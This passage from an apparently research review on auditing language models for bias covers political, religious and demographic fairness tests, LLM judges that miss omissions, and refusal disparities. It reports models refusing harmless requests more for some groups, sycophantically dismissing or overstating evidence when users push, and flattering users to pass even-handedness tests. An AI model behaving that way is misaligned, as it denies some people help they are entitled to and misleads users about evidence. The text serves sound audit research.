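Most responses took an outsider's position, made no generalisations about groups and showed few human-like cues. Ministral wrote as an insider most often. It also generalised most, followed by Gemma and then Llama, and this order held in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic compared. Writing as an insider was largely unrelated to generalising, and following the maxims was also mostly unrelated to the other dimensions.

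Insider positioning went together with empathy, validation and emotion. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that part of this link may come from the measurement. The first person in "I understand how frustrating that is" is a cue for both an insider's voice and empathy, so the same words can trigger both labels. To test this, an auditor could keep the pronouns fixed, vary the emotional content, and score the results with a judge from another model family.

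Two people checked 150 responses for each dimension and decided whether the judge's labels were correct.

| Label | First annotator agreed | Second annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 75% | 100% |
| Outsider | 99% | 96% |
| Generalising | 71% | 71% |
| Not generalising | 100% | 98% |
| Maxim of quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Maxim of relation | 51% | 73% |

The judge's high accuracy for "not generalising" is weak evidence that it can find generalisations, because most responses have none. Suppose the judge labels 15% of a model's responses as generalising. If 71% of those labels are correct, the judge has correctly identified generalisations in about 10.7% of all responses. Up to 2% of the remaining 85% may be generalisations it missed, which adds at most 1.7 points. The real rate would lie between about 10.7% and 12.4%. This correction assumes the judge makes mistakes equally often for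 every country. If it wrongly flags more responses about Korea than about Russia, it will create a disparity between the two.

The scores for relation are too unreliable to conclude much from. The maxims also reflect Western ideas of good conversation, so the judge may penalise an indirect or elaborate answer that would be polite in another culture. This is why Pawar and colleagues used the maxims only to compare models within a country.

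FRANZ cannot yet show that a model treats one country worse than another, because people in different countries asked different questions. But each prompt contained the name of the Reddit community. An auditor could make a counterfactual pair by sending the same question twice with only that name changed, and then compare the labels.

### GPF-LiveNews: one event for 42 audiences

*GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) holds the event constant and changes the audience. It takes a headline and short description from the BBC or Reuters and adds a statement of identity, such as "I am Muslim" or "I am a student". Using fresh news makes it less likely that developers have already trained a model on the test.

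The protocol has 42 identity labels in six dimensions: race, religion, gender and sexuality, geography, socioeconomic position and politics. It combines each label with seven types of question. The questions cover the news item's impact on the reader, its significance, its effect on the reader's community, its relation to the reader's values, whether it reinforces stereotypes, which policies or actions matter to the reader, and how the reader should feel. One news item therefore produces 42 × 7 = 294 prompts for each model.

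The researchers then compare sets of responses, such as the seven answers to the same question from readers of different religions. Their semantic signal is the average distance between all pairs of responses in a set:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(r_i,r_j)\right)$$

Here n is the number of identities in the set, and cos(r_i, r_j) is the similarity between the numerical representations of two responses. Seven religions give 21 pairs. Because responses also vary by chance, the researchers calculate a corrected score by subtracting the average distance between repeated responses to the same identity. If responses to different religions are 0.30 apart and repeated responses to the same religion are 0.25 apart, the corrected score is 0.05. The formula replaces negative results with zero, which pushes the average up slightly. Even if a model treats everyone alike, chance will raise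 some results above zero, and there are no negative results to offset them.

The other signal is sentiment disparity. A word-based tool called VADER rates each response from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the researchers calculate the gap between the highest and lowest ratings in the set. This gap tends to grow with the number of identities. If the ratings are normally distributed and differ only by chance, the expected gap is about 28% wider among the nine socioeconomic identities than among the five political ones. The researchers also report the ratings' average distance from their mean, which is much less sensitive to the number of identities.

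The study tested 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on four batches of news. Questions about policies and actions produced the highest semantic scores, averaging 0.072, compared with 0.053 for the next-highest type. Across identity dimensions, average semantic scores ranged from 0.039 for politics to 0.070 for gender and sexuality. Sentiment disparity hardly varied, averaging between 0.50 and 0.52 for every dimension and type of question. An audit of sentiment alone would therefore have missed most of the variation.

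Some models' scores also varied greatly from one batch of news to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average semantic score of 0.061 with a standard deviation of 0.036 across the four batches, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an average of 0.039 with a standard deviation of 0.004. A ranking based on one day's news could easily misplace a model that varies as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The semantic signal measures wording more than meaning, because Haque and colleagues represented the responses with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to unusual ones. The sentences "This strike may delay your train, as a student" and "This strike may delay your train, as a veteran" give both readers the same news. They share eight of their nine words, so even a simple word count gives a distance of 1 − 8/9, or 0.11. Conversely, two responses can recommend opposite actions while sharing most of their vocabulary.

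A change in framing does not by itself prove harm. News about cuts to disability benefits affects a disabled reader more than most others, and a helpful answer should reflect that. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) also included instructions to explain the impact on demographic groups and avoid generic statements, which encouraged the models to tailor their answers. A low score does not prove fairness either, because a model can give everyone the same bad answer.

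Haque and colleagues treat a high score as a reason for a person to read the responses. They did not include human review in their study, so they could not tell what share of the variation was unfair. They suggest separating news that affects groups differently, such as a story about immigration, from news that does not, such as a weather forecast. A large difference in the answers about the weather would be much harder to justify.

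### Blame and excuse in explanations

An explanation can favour one side without insulting the other. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, describes a model's answers about a workplace conflict. Asked why others might think a woman lacked emotional control, the model replied that stereotypes lead people to misread a normal reaction. Asked about a man, it replied that he openly shows strong emotions and so appears unable to regulate them. In the first answer the observers are at fault, while in the second the man's own behaviour is.

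Han examines four features of such explanations:

- attribution, or where the text locates the cause
- responsibility, or who has to answer for the problem
- mitigation, or who gets the benefit of the doubt
- grievance uptake, or whether the text treats a complaint as reasonable

A difference in any of them may still be justified. For example, if observers judge women's anger more harshly, an accurate explanation should mention it.

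Han breaks the comparison into three stages to investigate the cause of a difference. One set of prompts is about an employee whom colleagues keep interrupting in meetings.

1. The surface prompts name the group and change nothing else, so one employee is Black and the other is White.
2. The structural prompts remove the group names and describe two positions. Colleagues readily question the authority of a person in one position and take it for granted in the other.
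3. The conditional prompts restore the group names and add evidence. Each employee appears once with evidence of weak authority and once with evidence of secure authority.

The conditional prompts are the most informative about fairness. If the explanations for the two employees become similar when the evidence is the same, the model was probably using race to fill in missing information. If they still differ, the group name is changing the explanation even though the prompt supplies the relevant facts. The structural prompts are harder to interpret because they describe unequal positions, and a good answer should reflect that inequality.

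The main test had 32 families, each with two surface prompts, two structural prompts, four conditional prompts and one prompt about the general principle. The surface comparison overstated the difference in 12 families for GPT-5.1 and 11 for GPT-5 mini, meaning that a large gap shrank in the structural version. Han classifies the remaining 20 and 21 families as stable, but some of these showed little difference at any stage, so not all of them are confirmed cases of bias.

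The automatic scores depended heavily on the scoring method. Han applied three methods to GPT-5.1's results, and the table gives the average difference between the two sides for each method.

| Scoring method | Surface | Structural | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older overall score | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Score based on specific features | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Direct comparison of the two texts | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

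Prompts that changed only the group name produced the largest differences of any prompt type on the older score, but the smallest on the score based on specific features. In a smaller test on contested subjects, the surface difference for GPT-5.1 was 1.25 with the feature-based score and zero with the direct comparison. Depending on the method, an auditor could therefore report a serious problem or none.

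Some patterns did not fit any score for a single pair. In one family, one prompt defended a diversity hiring policy and another described it as reverse discrimination. Given supporting evidence, the model leaned towards the policy in both answers. A score for the difference between the answers would be low, even though their agreement was the pattern that mattered. Human readers did not settle every case either. Han selected 20 cases for a second reader, who broadly confirmed eight readings and disagreed with six. The other six involved patterns that a single-pair score could not capture.

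### Separating a wrong claim from a change of tone

When two texts differ, an auditor needs to know whether the model changed its claims or only how it expressed them. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) separates the two in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The study concerns pressure from users and does not compare social groups, but its method would also work for a bias audit.

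Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four kinds of experimental result. The first showed a real effect. The second was confounded, because response length explained the apparent effect. The third was a null result (no effect) from a large sample, and the fourth was a null result from a sample too small to settle the question. Each summary came with one of four instructions: describe the results neutrally, be completely honest, criticise them brutally, or make the strongest case for their significance. The researchers collected 30 responses for each of the 16 combinations, 480 in all.

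An LLM judge compared every response with the correct interpretation, which the tested model never received. The judge set one flag if the model's conclusion was wrong, and another if the conclusion was essentially right but the tone was too positive or too negative.

| Result in the data | Instruction | Wrong conclusion | Changed tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | Criticise brutally | 97% | 100% |
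| Confounded effect | Criticise brutally | 0% | 83% |
| Null, large sample | Argue for significance | 0% | 90% |
| Null, small sample | Argue for significance | 100% | 97% |

A factual audit would have found no errors in the second and third rows, even though the tone changed in most responses. In the first row, the harsh instruction led the model to dismiss a real effect. In the last row, the model usually refused to claim an effect, as it should, but made the subtler error of presenting the small study as good evidence that no effect exists.

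The tone flag is defined to apply only when the conclusion is right, but in the first and last rows the judge set both flags on nearly every response, so the flags overlap. A clearer design would record any change of tone, whether or not the conclusion is right, and then count the responses with only a wrong claim, only a changed tone, both or neither. The change of tone is also unsurprising, since the user had asked for harsh criticism or enthusiasm.

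A bias audit would vary the name in the prompt instead of the instruction. Suppose Mr Smith's summary says he "has fallen twice in the past month", while Mrs Smith's mentions "two little tumbles this month". Both give the right number, so the judge would find no factual error, but it would flag the tone of Mrs Smith's summary because "little tumbles" makes the falls sound less serious. Nobody asked for this change of tone, unlike the brutal criticism, which the user demanded.

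### Political bias tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two large developers have published their own tests of how models handle political subjects. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 US topics. The five range from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades every response on five axes.

| Axis | What the grader penalises |
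|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one legitimate view or leaving out others, when the user has not asked for one side |
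| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

These axes cover evaluation, framing, omission and refusal, but not factual accuracy. OpenAI notes that a slanted answer can consist entirely of correct facts.

Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect. The bias was usually personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation. OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero either, so a small positive score may only reflect how strict the grader is.

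OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is lower than the rate for political questions would be. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US Claude conversations touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share for ChatGPT responses were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low but 17 times the published figure.

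Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares responses to pairs of prompts that take opposing political sides on the same topic, such as requests for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The responses have to differ in content, so the grader checks whether they are equally helpful. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The grader also records whether each response acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses.

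The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The results for four of the six models follow.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok 4 but was far less even-handed, so a score on one measure cannot replace a score on the other.

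To check its grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. The largest gap was for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A grader that rewards a polite tone can miss cases where one side gets an essay and the other gets only an acknowledgement.

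Newer Claude models score higher on even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 a score of 99% in October 2026. It found no published number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for that score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Earlier, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives.

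The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated publication, also ran 36 pairs of its own with a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the 99% figure.

A model that flatters everyone can pass Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which compares pairs of responses. If the model agrees as warmly with a liberal user as with a conservative one, the two responses match in depth and helpfulness. OpenAI's grader would penalise both for escalation. Comparing pairs is also a problem when the evidence favours one side, because Anthropic's grader checks for evidence of similar strength in both responses. If ten good studies support one claim and none supports its opposite, a model can meet that standard only by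 overstating the weaker case or leaving out some of the evidence for the stronger one.

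## How do audits detect omissions and refusals?

A scorer can mark words of praise or false claims in a text, but can't mark information that isn't there. Nothing in Mrs Smith's first summary suggests that she fell twice, so the auditor has to decide beforehand what a text should contain. Refusals, which leave out everything the user asked for, are easier to notice, but auditors often delete them before scoring, which can hide a large difference between groups.

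### Three baselines for omissions

An auditor can find omissions in a model's summary by comparing it with the source document. The Smith notes record two falls, so a summary that does not mention them has omitted something. Every summary leaves out some of its source, and the auditor cannot tell from the notes whether the falls matter more than the person's good mood. The source may also be unfair. If a social worker records a man's falls but not a woman's, the model can summarise both sets of notes faithfully and her falls will still be missing.

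Advice usually has no source document to compare it with, so the auditor can instead list what a good answer would cover and check the answers to every group against that list. For questions about a job offer, the list might include negotiating the salary. The audit then depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the list. If they forgot about pensions, the audit won't detect answers that leave pensions out.

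The auditor can also use the answers to another group as the baseline instead of a list. If a model suggests negotiating the salary in 60% of its answers to men and 35% of its answers to women, that is a disparity whether or not anyone listed the topic beforehand. Berman and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they counted how often a model left out the author of a quotation. But the method misses anything the model leaves out for everyone, such as the falls if both Smith summaries omitted them. Like FiSCo, it also doesn't show which group got the better answer.

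### Religion in everyday advice

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested models for only one kind of omission, leaving out religion. They define omissive bias as a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. Their AllFaith benchmark has 150 questions that do not ask about religion but could have a religious answer, such as how to practise forgiveness or whether friends may lie to each other. Of these, 109 come from real ChatGPT conversations and 41 from religious sources and universities.

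An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each answer from 0 (no religious content) to 4 (mostly religious). The researchers then reduced every score to 0 or 1, so a passing mention of prayer counted as much as a mostly religious answer. The average over 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

Every answer leaves out most of what someone could say on the subject, so calling a particular omission a bias takes a value judgement. A reader who thinks religion has no place in marriage advice will find nothing missing from a secular answer. Wingate and colleagues reply that they are not deciding which values a model should hold, and that a secular answer is not necessarily neutral. They surveyed 1,125 people in the US instead of relying on their own judgement. Each person read ten questions from a pool of 343 and rated,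 from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The ratings averaged about 3 ("maybe"), and even non-religious people gave moderate ratings.

The survey makes the value judgement less arbitrary but does not remove it. People sometimes expect to hear things that are not relevant. For example, "How old is the universe?" had an average rating of at least 3, though "13.8 billion years" is arguably a complete answer. More religious people also expected more religion in the answers, so a survey in a more secular country might set a lower baseline.

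The average score of 0.084 is low partly because the researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions where the models fell furthest short of what people expected, so it is not an estimate for everyday questions in general. The scoring also appears to contain at least one mistake. An example answer that suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor" scored 0, but under the rubric a passing mention in a list should earn a 1. The paper contradicts itself about grief. The abstract lists it among the subjects on which models rarely mention religion, while the results section places it among those with higher scores.

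The benchmark also doesn't compare one religion with another. A model that always suggested a priest and never an imam would get full marks. To find that disparity, an auditor would have to count mentions of each religion separately, or vary the user's stated faith and compare the answers.

### Why LLM judges overlook omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM judges detect facts missing from AI-written notes of medical consultations. The study does not compare groups of patients, but it matters for bias audits because a judge that misses most omissions will also miss most of the difference in omissions between groups.

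The researchers first needed notes with a known gap. They could not use the reference notes that clinicians had written for public datasets, because each of the 98 they checked differed materially from its transcript. Instead, they had one model list the facts in each transcript and three others check the list, then used the list to repair the note. They then deleted one fact from a copy of the repaired note. Medical notes repeat facts, which made this difficult. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. The flawed copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202.

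Fox and colleagues then built eight judges by varying three choices: whether to check only accuracy or also completeness, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether to ask the judge once or eight times. They measured how often each judge rated the flawed note below its intact copy, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The rates ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

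An auditor normally has no intact copy to compare a text against. On single notes, the judge with the best score on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the intact ones. The two yes-or-no judges that also checked completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the intact notes. Rewording the prompt did not produce a usable judge. Fox and colleagues suggest that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Omissions may not be especially hard for people to catch. In an earlier study they cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

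Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The researchers tested two versions of this approach.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

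An ordinary judge that received the list but still gave one overall score closed only about a third of the performance gap. The method with separate checks also worked better when it flagged any note that lacked a critical fact than when it averaged the results. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average, so notes with an omission still covered 92.9% of the listed facts, compared with 95.3% for intact notes. In one test, averaging caught 7.6% of omissions, while the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

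Both methods still missed most omissions. When another part of the note restated the deleted fact, separate checks caught none of 57 cases and the long prompt caught four. Fox and colleagues also tried both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, and the share of apparently sound notes that the methods flagged rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. An auditor would therefore have to measure a judge's errors on the kind of text being audited.

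A simple calculation shows what these errors do to a bias audit. Suppose that a share p of the texts about a group has an omission, and that the judge flags a share d of those texts and a share f of the complete ones. The judge then flags pd + (1 − p)f of all texts about the group. If d and f are the same for both groups, the difference between the groups is

$$D_{\text{flagged}} = (d - f)\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

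In the Smith example, the two omission rates differed by 18 points. With separate checks for each fact, d − f is 0.219, so the audit would report a gap of about 3.9 points. With the best of the ordinary judges, it would report 0.3 points. At 100 summaries per group, an auditor could not distinguish either gap from zero. Dividing the reported gap by d − f recovers the true gap on average but enlarges the random error by the same factor. A closed question such as "does this summary mention the falls?" works better because it gives the judge a specific fact to look for.

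### Uneven coverage of a source

A summary can also distort its source by neglecting a whole part of it or changing its tone. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured both distortions in summaries of news interviews and product reviews, but they did not compare social groups.

The paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), explains the measurements. GPT-4o mini labels the framing of each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the score for changed framing is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's. To detect uneven coverage, a program splits the source into three equal parts and calculates the summary's similarity to each. It counts a summary as favouring the beginning if its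 similarity to the first part exceeds its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05.

In the final version, which covers five model families, the label changed in 26.42% of cases and the summary favoured the beginning in 10.12%. Alessa and colleagues also found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, so such changes can affect decisions.

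Neither score shows that a summary is bad. If a news interview makes its main points at the start, for example, a good summary would most resemble the beginning. A bias auditor would calculate both scores for each group and compare the results across groups.

Counterfactual pairs can miss one way that uneven coverage might harm a group. Suppose social workers tend to put medical problems first in notes about men and family life first in notes about women. A model that favours the beginning of a note would drop more of the women's medical problems, even if it ignored gender. A pair like the Smith notes would not reveal this because both copies present the information in the same order. The auditor would also need real notes about men and women.

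### Refusals as outcomes

The harm from a refusal depends on the request. If a model refuses to explain a benefits form to immigrants, they lose help that other people get. If it refuses to write a hateful essay about immigrants, the refusal protects them, and the groups it does write such essays about are worse off.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied hateful requests. They took 800 templates, such as a request for an essay on why members of some group should not hold important jobs, and filled each with 41 groups, one at a time, to make 32,800 prompts. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. They sorted the responses into refusals, compliance and partial refusals, in which the model writes the text but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning.

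The models refused more often when asked to attack some groups than others, which Khorramrouz and Levy call selective refusal bias. Across the models, refusal rates were highest for Mexicans among nationalities, Jews among religions, and transgender men and women among genders. They were lowest for Americans, Canadians and the French, for Taoists, and for men and women. The differences were statistically significant in every case except GPT-4o on gender.

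The figures for full refusals are more reliable than the split between partial refusal and compliance. Compared with human labels, the automatic classifier had an F-score of 0.98 for full refusals but only 0.56 for partial refusals and 0.54 for compliance. The researchers also ran each prompt only once. Equal refusal rates alone would not have been a good result, because a model that wrote every hateful text would also show no disparity.

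When a model refuses a harmless request, the person asking is usually the one who loses out. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals became more common when the user's message stated that he was Black. They nearly disappeared when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English and did not mention race. An audit that used only one of these cues would have misrepresented how the models treat Black users.

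### What happens when an audit drops refusals

Suppose a model receives 100 requests for help with a benefits form from users who say they were born in the US, and 100 from users who say they are immigrants. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | US-born | Immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals | 5 | 40 |
| Answers | 95 | 60 |
| Useful answers | 76 | 48 |
| Useful answers as a share of answers | 80% | 80% |
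| Useful answers as a share of requests | 76% | 48% |

An auditor who deletes the refusals compares 80% with 80% and reports that the model treats both groups equally. But only 48 of the 100 immigrants got useful help, compared with 76 of the others. If r is the refusal rate and q is the share of answers that are useful, the share of users who get useful help is

$$H = (1 - r)\,q$$

An audit that deletes refusals measures only q, the quality of the answers, which is the same for both groups here. Even that equality can mislead, because the model may have refused the immigrants' hardest questions. The 60 it answered would then be easier than the other group's 95, and equal quality on easier questions means worse performance.

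Scoring refusals as ordinary text can distort the result more than excluding them. Suppose a model receives 100 prompts from each group and answers 95 from US-born users and 60 from immigrants. If 20% of the answers to each group contain a stereotype, that is 19 answers to US-born users and 12 to immigrants. A scorer that counts polite refusals as free of stereotypes would report rates of 19% and 12%, so the model would appear to treat immigrants better even though it helped them less.

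Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found this pattern in real responses. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and the other asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 and 33.

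The researchers then scored all the responses, including the refusals, with two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four LLM judges. None of these detected the difference in refusals. A Llama-based judge had flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, and including the refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03. The ratio rose for one word list, but only because its software split "can't" in two and the list contained "can". A better judge would also miss the difference, because it reads one response at a time and refusal rates can only be compared across many responses. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the scores for the answers.

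An audit should report differences in refusals before anyone tries to explain them. The researchers acknowledge that the refusals about North Koreans, for example, may have had to do with international sanctions rather than prejudice.

Audits can also miss refusals if they search only for set phrases. Kashif and colleagues' program searched for phrases such as "I can't", and at first it missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. This error would have reduced the ratio in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. Some refusals contain no such phrase. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that interpret images, also counts blank responses, as well as general statements about not judging by appearance when the model does not answer the question. By that count, Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Four of the six models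 hardly refused at all, so an average over all six would have made this gap look much smaller.

The same prompt can also get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 627 personas on questions about abortion stigma. The model refused 52, 64 and 55 personas on three runs, and 107 at least once, so each run alone showed only 49% to 60% of them.

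Kashif and colleagues recommend recording answers that begin with a disclaimer separately from refusals. In their first set, 28 of 160 answers about Americans opened with a statement that the model was only an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Because the model refused fewer requests about Americans, counting these disclaimers as refusals would have understated the difference between the two groups.

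## Does bias concentrate in evaluation and framing?

Current language models get most everyday facts right and rarely use slurs. One claim is that the remaining differences in how they treat groups lie mostly in how they judge people and present information. If this is true, an auditor with a small budget could concentrate on evaluation and framing and check the other components quickly, but such an audit would miss much of the unfairness if the claim is false.

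*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives some early support to the claim that bias concentrates in evaluation and framing. The review covers 24 studies published up to July 2024, 22 of which reported bias. In the newer GPT models, the bias appeared mainly in generated text, such as case descriptions and discharge instructions, and less in predictions, such as which diagnostic test a patient needs. But the studies applied different measures to different tasks, and some don't fit this pattern. One found no significant racial differences in healthcare text by GPT-3.5, while another found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

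### What would test the claim

An audit can find bias only in the components it scores, so a proper test would score several components of the same responses. FRANZ, for example, leaves out factual correctness by design, so its results cannot show whether framing differs more than facts do.

The test also needs a common scale. One candidate is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation of the individual scores:

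$$d = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{s}$$

A d of 0 means the two groups have the same average score. If d is 0.5 and the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a random response from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random response from the other group 64% of the time, compared with 50% when d is 0.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, come closest to such a test. They asked three models for advice in Spanish, changing only the Chilean name at the start of each request, which suggested the user's gender and, in one part of the study, their social status. They then scored the answers' language complexity, stance (sentiment, hedges such as "perhaps" and boosters such as "definitely") and content, including an LLM judge's rating of helpfulness.

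Across the nine subject areas, most differences were small and not significant. The largest were in employment advice. Those for GPT-4o mini are listed below, where a positive d means a higher score for names that suggest high status.

| Measure | d |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 0.48 |
| Depth of sentence structure | 0.33 |
| Helpfulness | 0.26 |
| Hedges | −0.23 |
| Boosters | −0.27 |

Sentiment has the largest effect, as the claim predicts. But helpfulness, which depends on whether the answer is complete and contains concrete steps, differs about as much as hedging and boosting do. The gap in sentence structure between high and low status grew to 0.69 among men, and the gap in helpfulness appeared only among women.

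These results did not hold for the other two models. Qwen 2.5 was more positive towards users with low-status names (d = −0.37), and Qwen 3.6 showed no significant differences in stance. The researchers made many comparisons and did not correct for all of them together, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. They also did not ask the models for a decision or check whether the facts in the answers changed.

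### Summaries of care records

The best evidence for the claim comes from Rickman's study of long-term care. It uses real descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers in a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 corrected the spelling, then wrote a second version of each description with the gender swapped. Rickman removed pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, and descriptions that a swap would make absurd, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. This left 617 pairs.

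Four models summarised both versions of each of the 617 descriptions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models released in 2024, and BART and T5 date from 2019. The analysis compared summaries about men and women by sentiment and by how often they used individual words and terms from four themes.

| Model | Sentiment | Themes | Words with a significant difference |
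|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | More positive for women | More about physical health, mental health and appearance for men | 34 |
| BART | Two classifiers gave opposite results | More subjective language for men | 21 |
| T5 | More positive for men | No difference | 2 |
| Llama 3 | No difference | No difference | 0 |

One classifier, which labels each sentence as positive or negative, rated Gemma's sentences about women as positive 4.2 percentage points more often than its sentences about men. This may be because Gemma mentioned health less often in summaries about women. It used terms for physical health 15,065 times in summaries about men and 14,391 times in those about women, a difference of about 5%. For mental health the difference was 8%. As in the invented Smith summaries, leaving out health problems makes a text sound more positive, so an auditor who looked only at sentiment might have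 concluded that Gemma favoured women.

Gemma's word choices played down women's needs. It used "unable" (373 times against 276), "complex" (167 against 105) and "disabled" (18 against 1) more for men than for women. "Despite" was more common for women (753 against 478), often in statements that a woman managed well despite her impairments. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

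The common word split most unevenly between women's and men's summaries was the seemingly harmless "text", which occurred 5,042 times in women's and 2,726 times in men's. This was because Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him. Opening with the document makes the person less prominent and, in a short summary, takes up space that could have described her needs.

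Rickman searched the notes and all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms to find out whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. A summary contained a term missing from the notes only 18 times, 11 for women and seven for men. As the claim predicts, an audit of invented diagnoses would have found almost nothing, even though Gemma treated men and women differently.

The details give weaker support to the idea that bias concentrates in evaluation and framing. The missing illnesses are omissions, which a judge reading one summary at a time for tone and word choice would not notice. Gemma's summaries used subjective language such as "dirty" and "rude", the theme closest to evaluation, almost equally often for women (22,143 uses) and men (22,153). Gemma's bias was therefore mostly in framing and omission, and an auditor who only counted harsh judgements would have missed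 it.

The check for invented diagnoses also covers only one kind of factual error. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man was "unable" to receive chemotherapy and that it was "not recommended" for the woman. Those are different medical situations, so at least one summary may misreport the notes, but neither contains an invented diagnosis.

Llama 3 had no significant differences on any of the three measures, so a model does not have to shift its bias from facts into framing. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma appeared again in a second analysis of about 400 synthetic care notes. Both models are now old, so the study is better evidence of where an auditor should look than of how current models behave.

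### Reference letters and targeted messages

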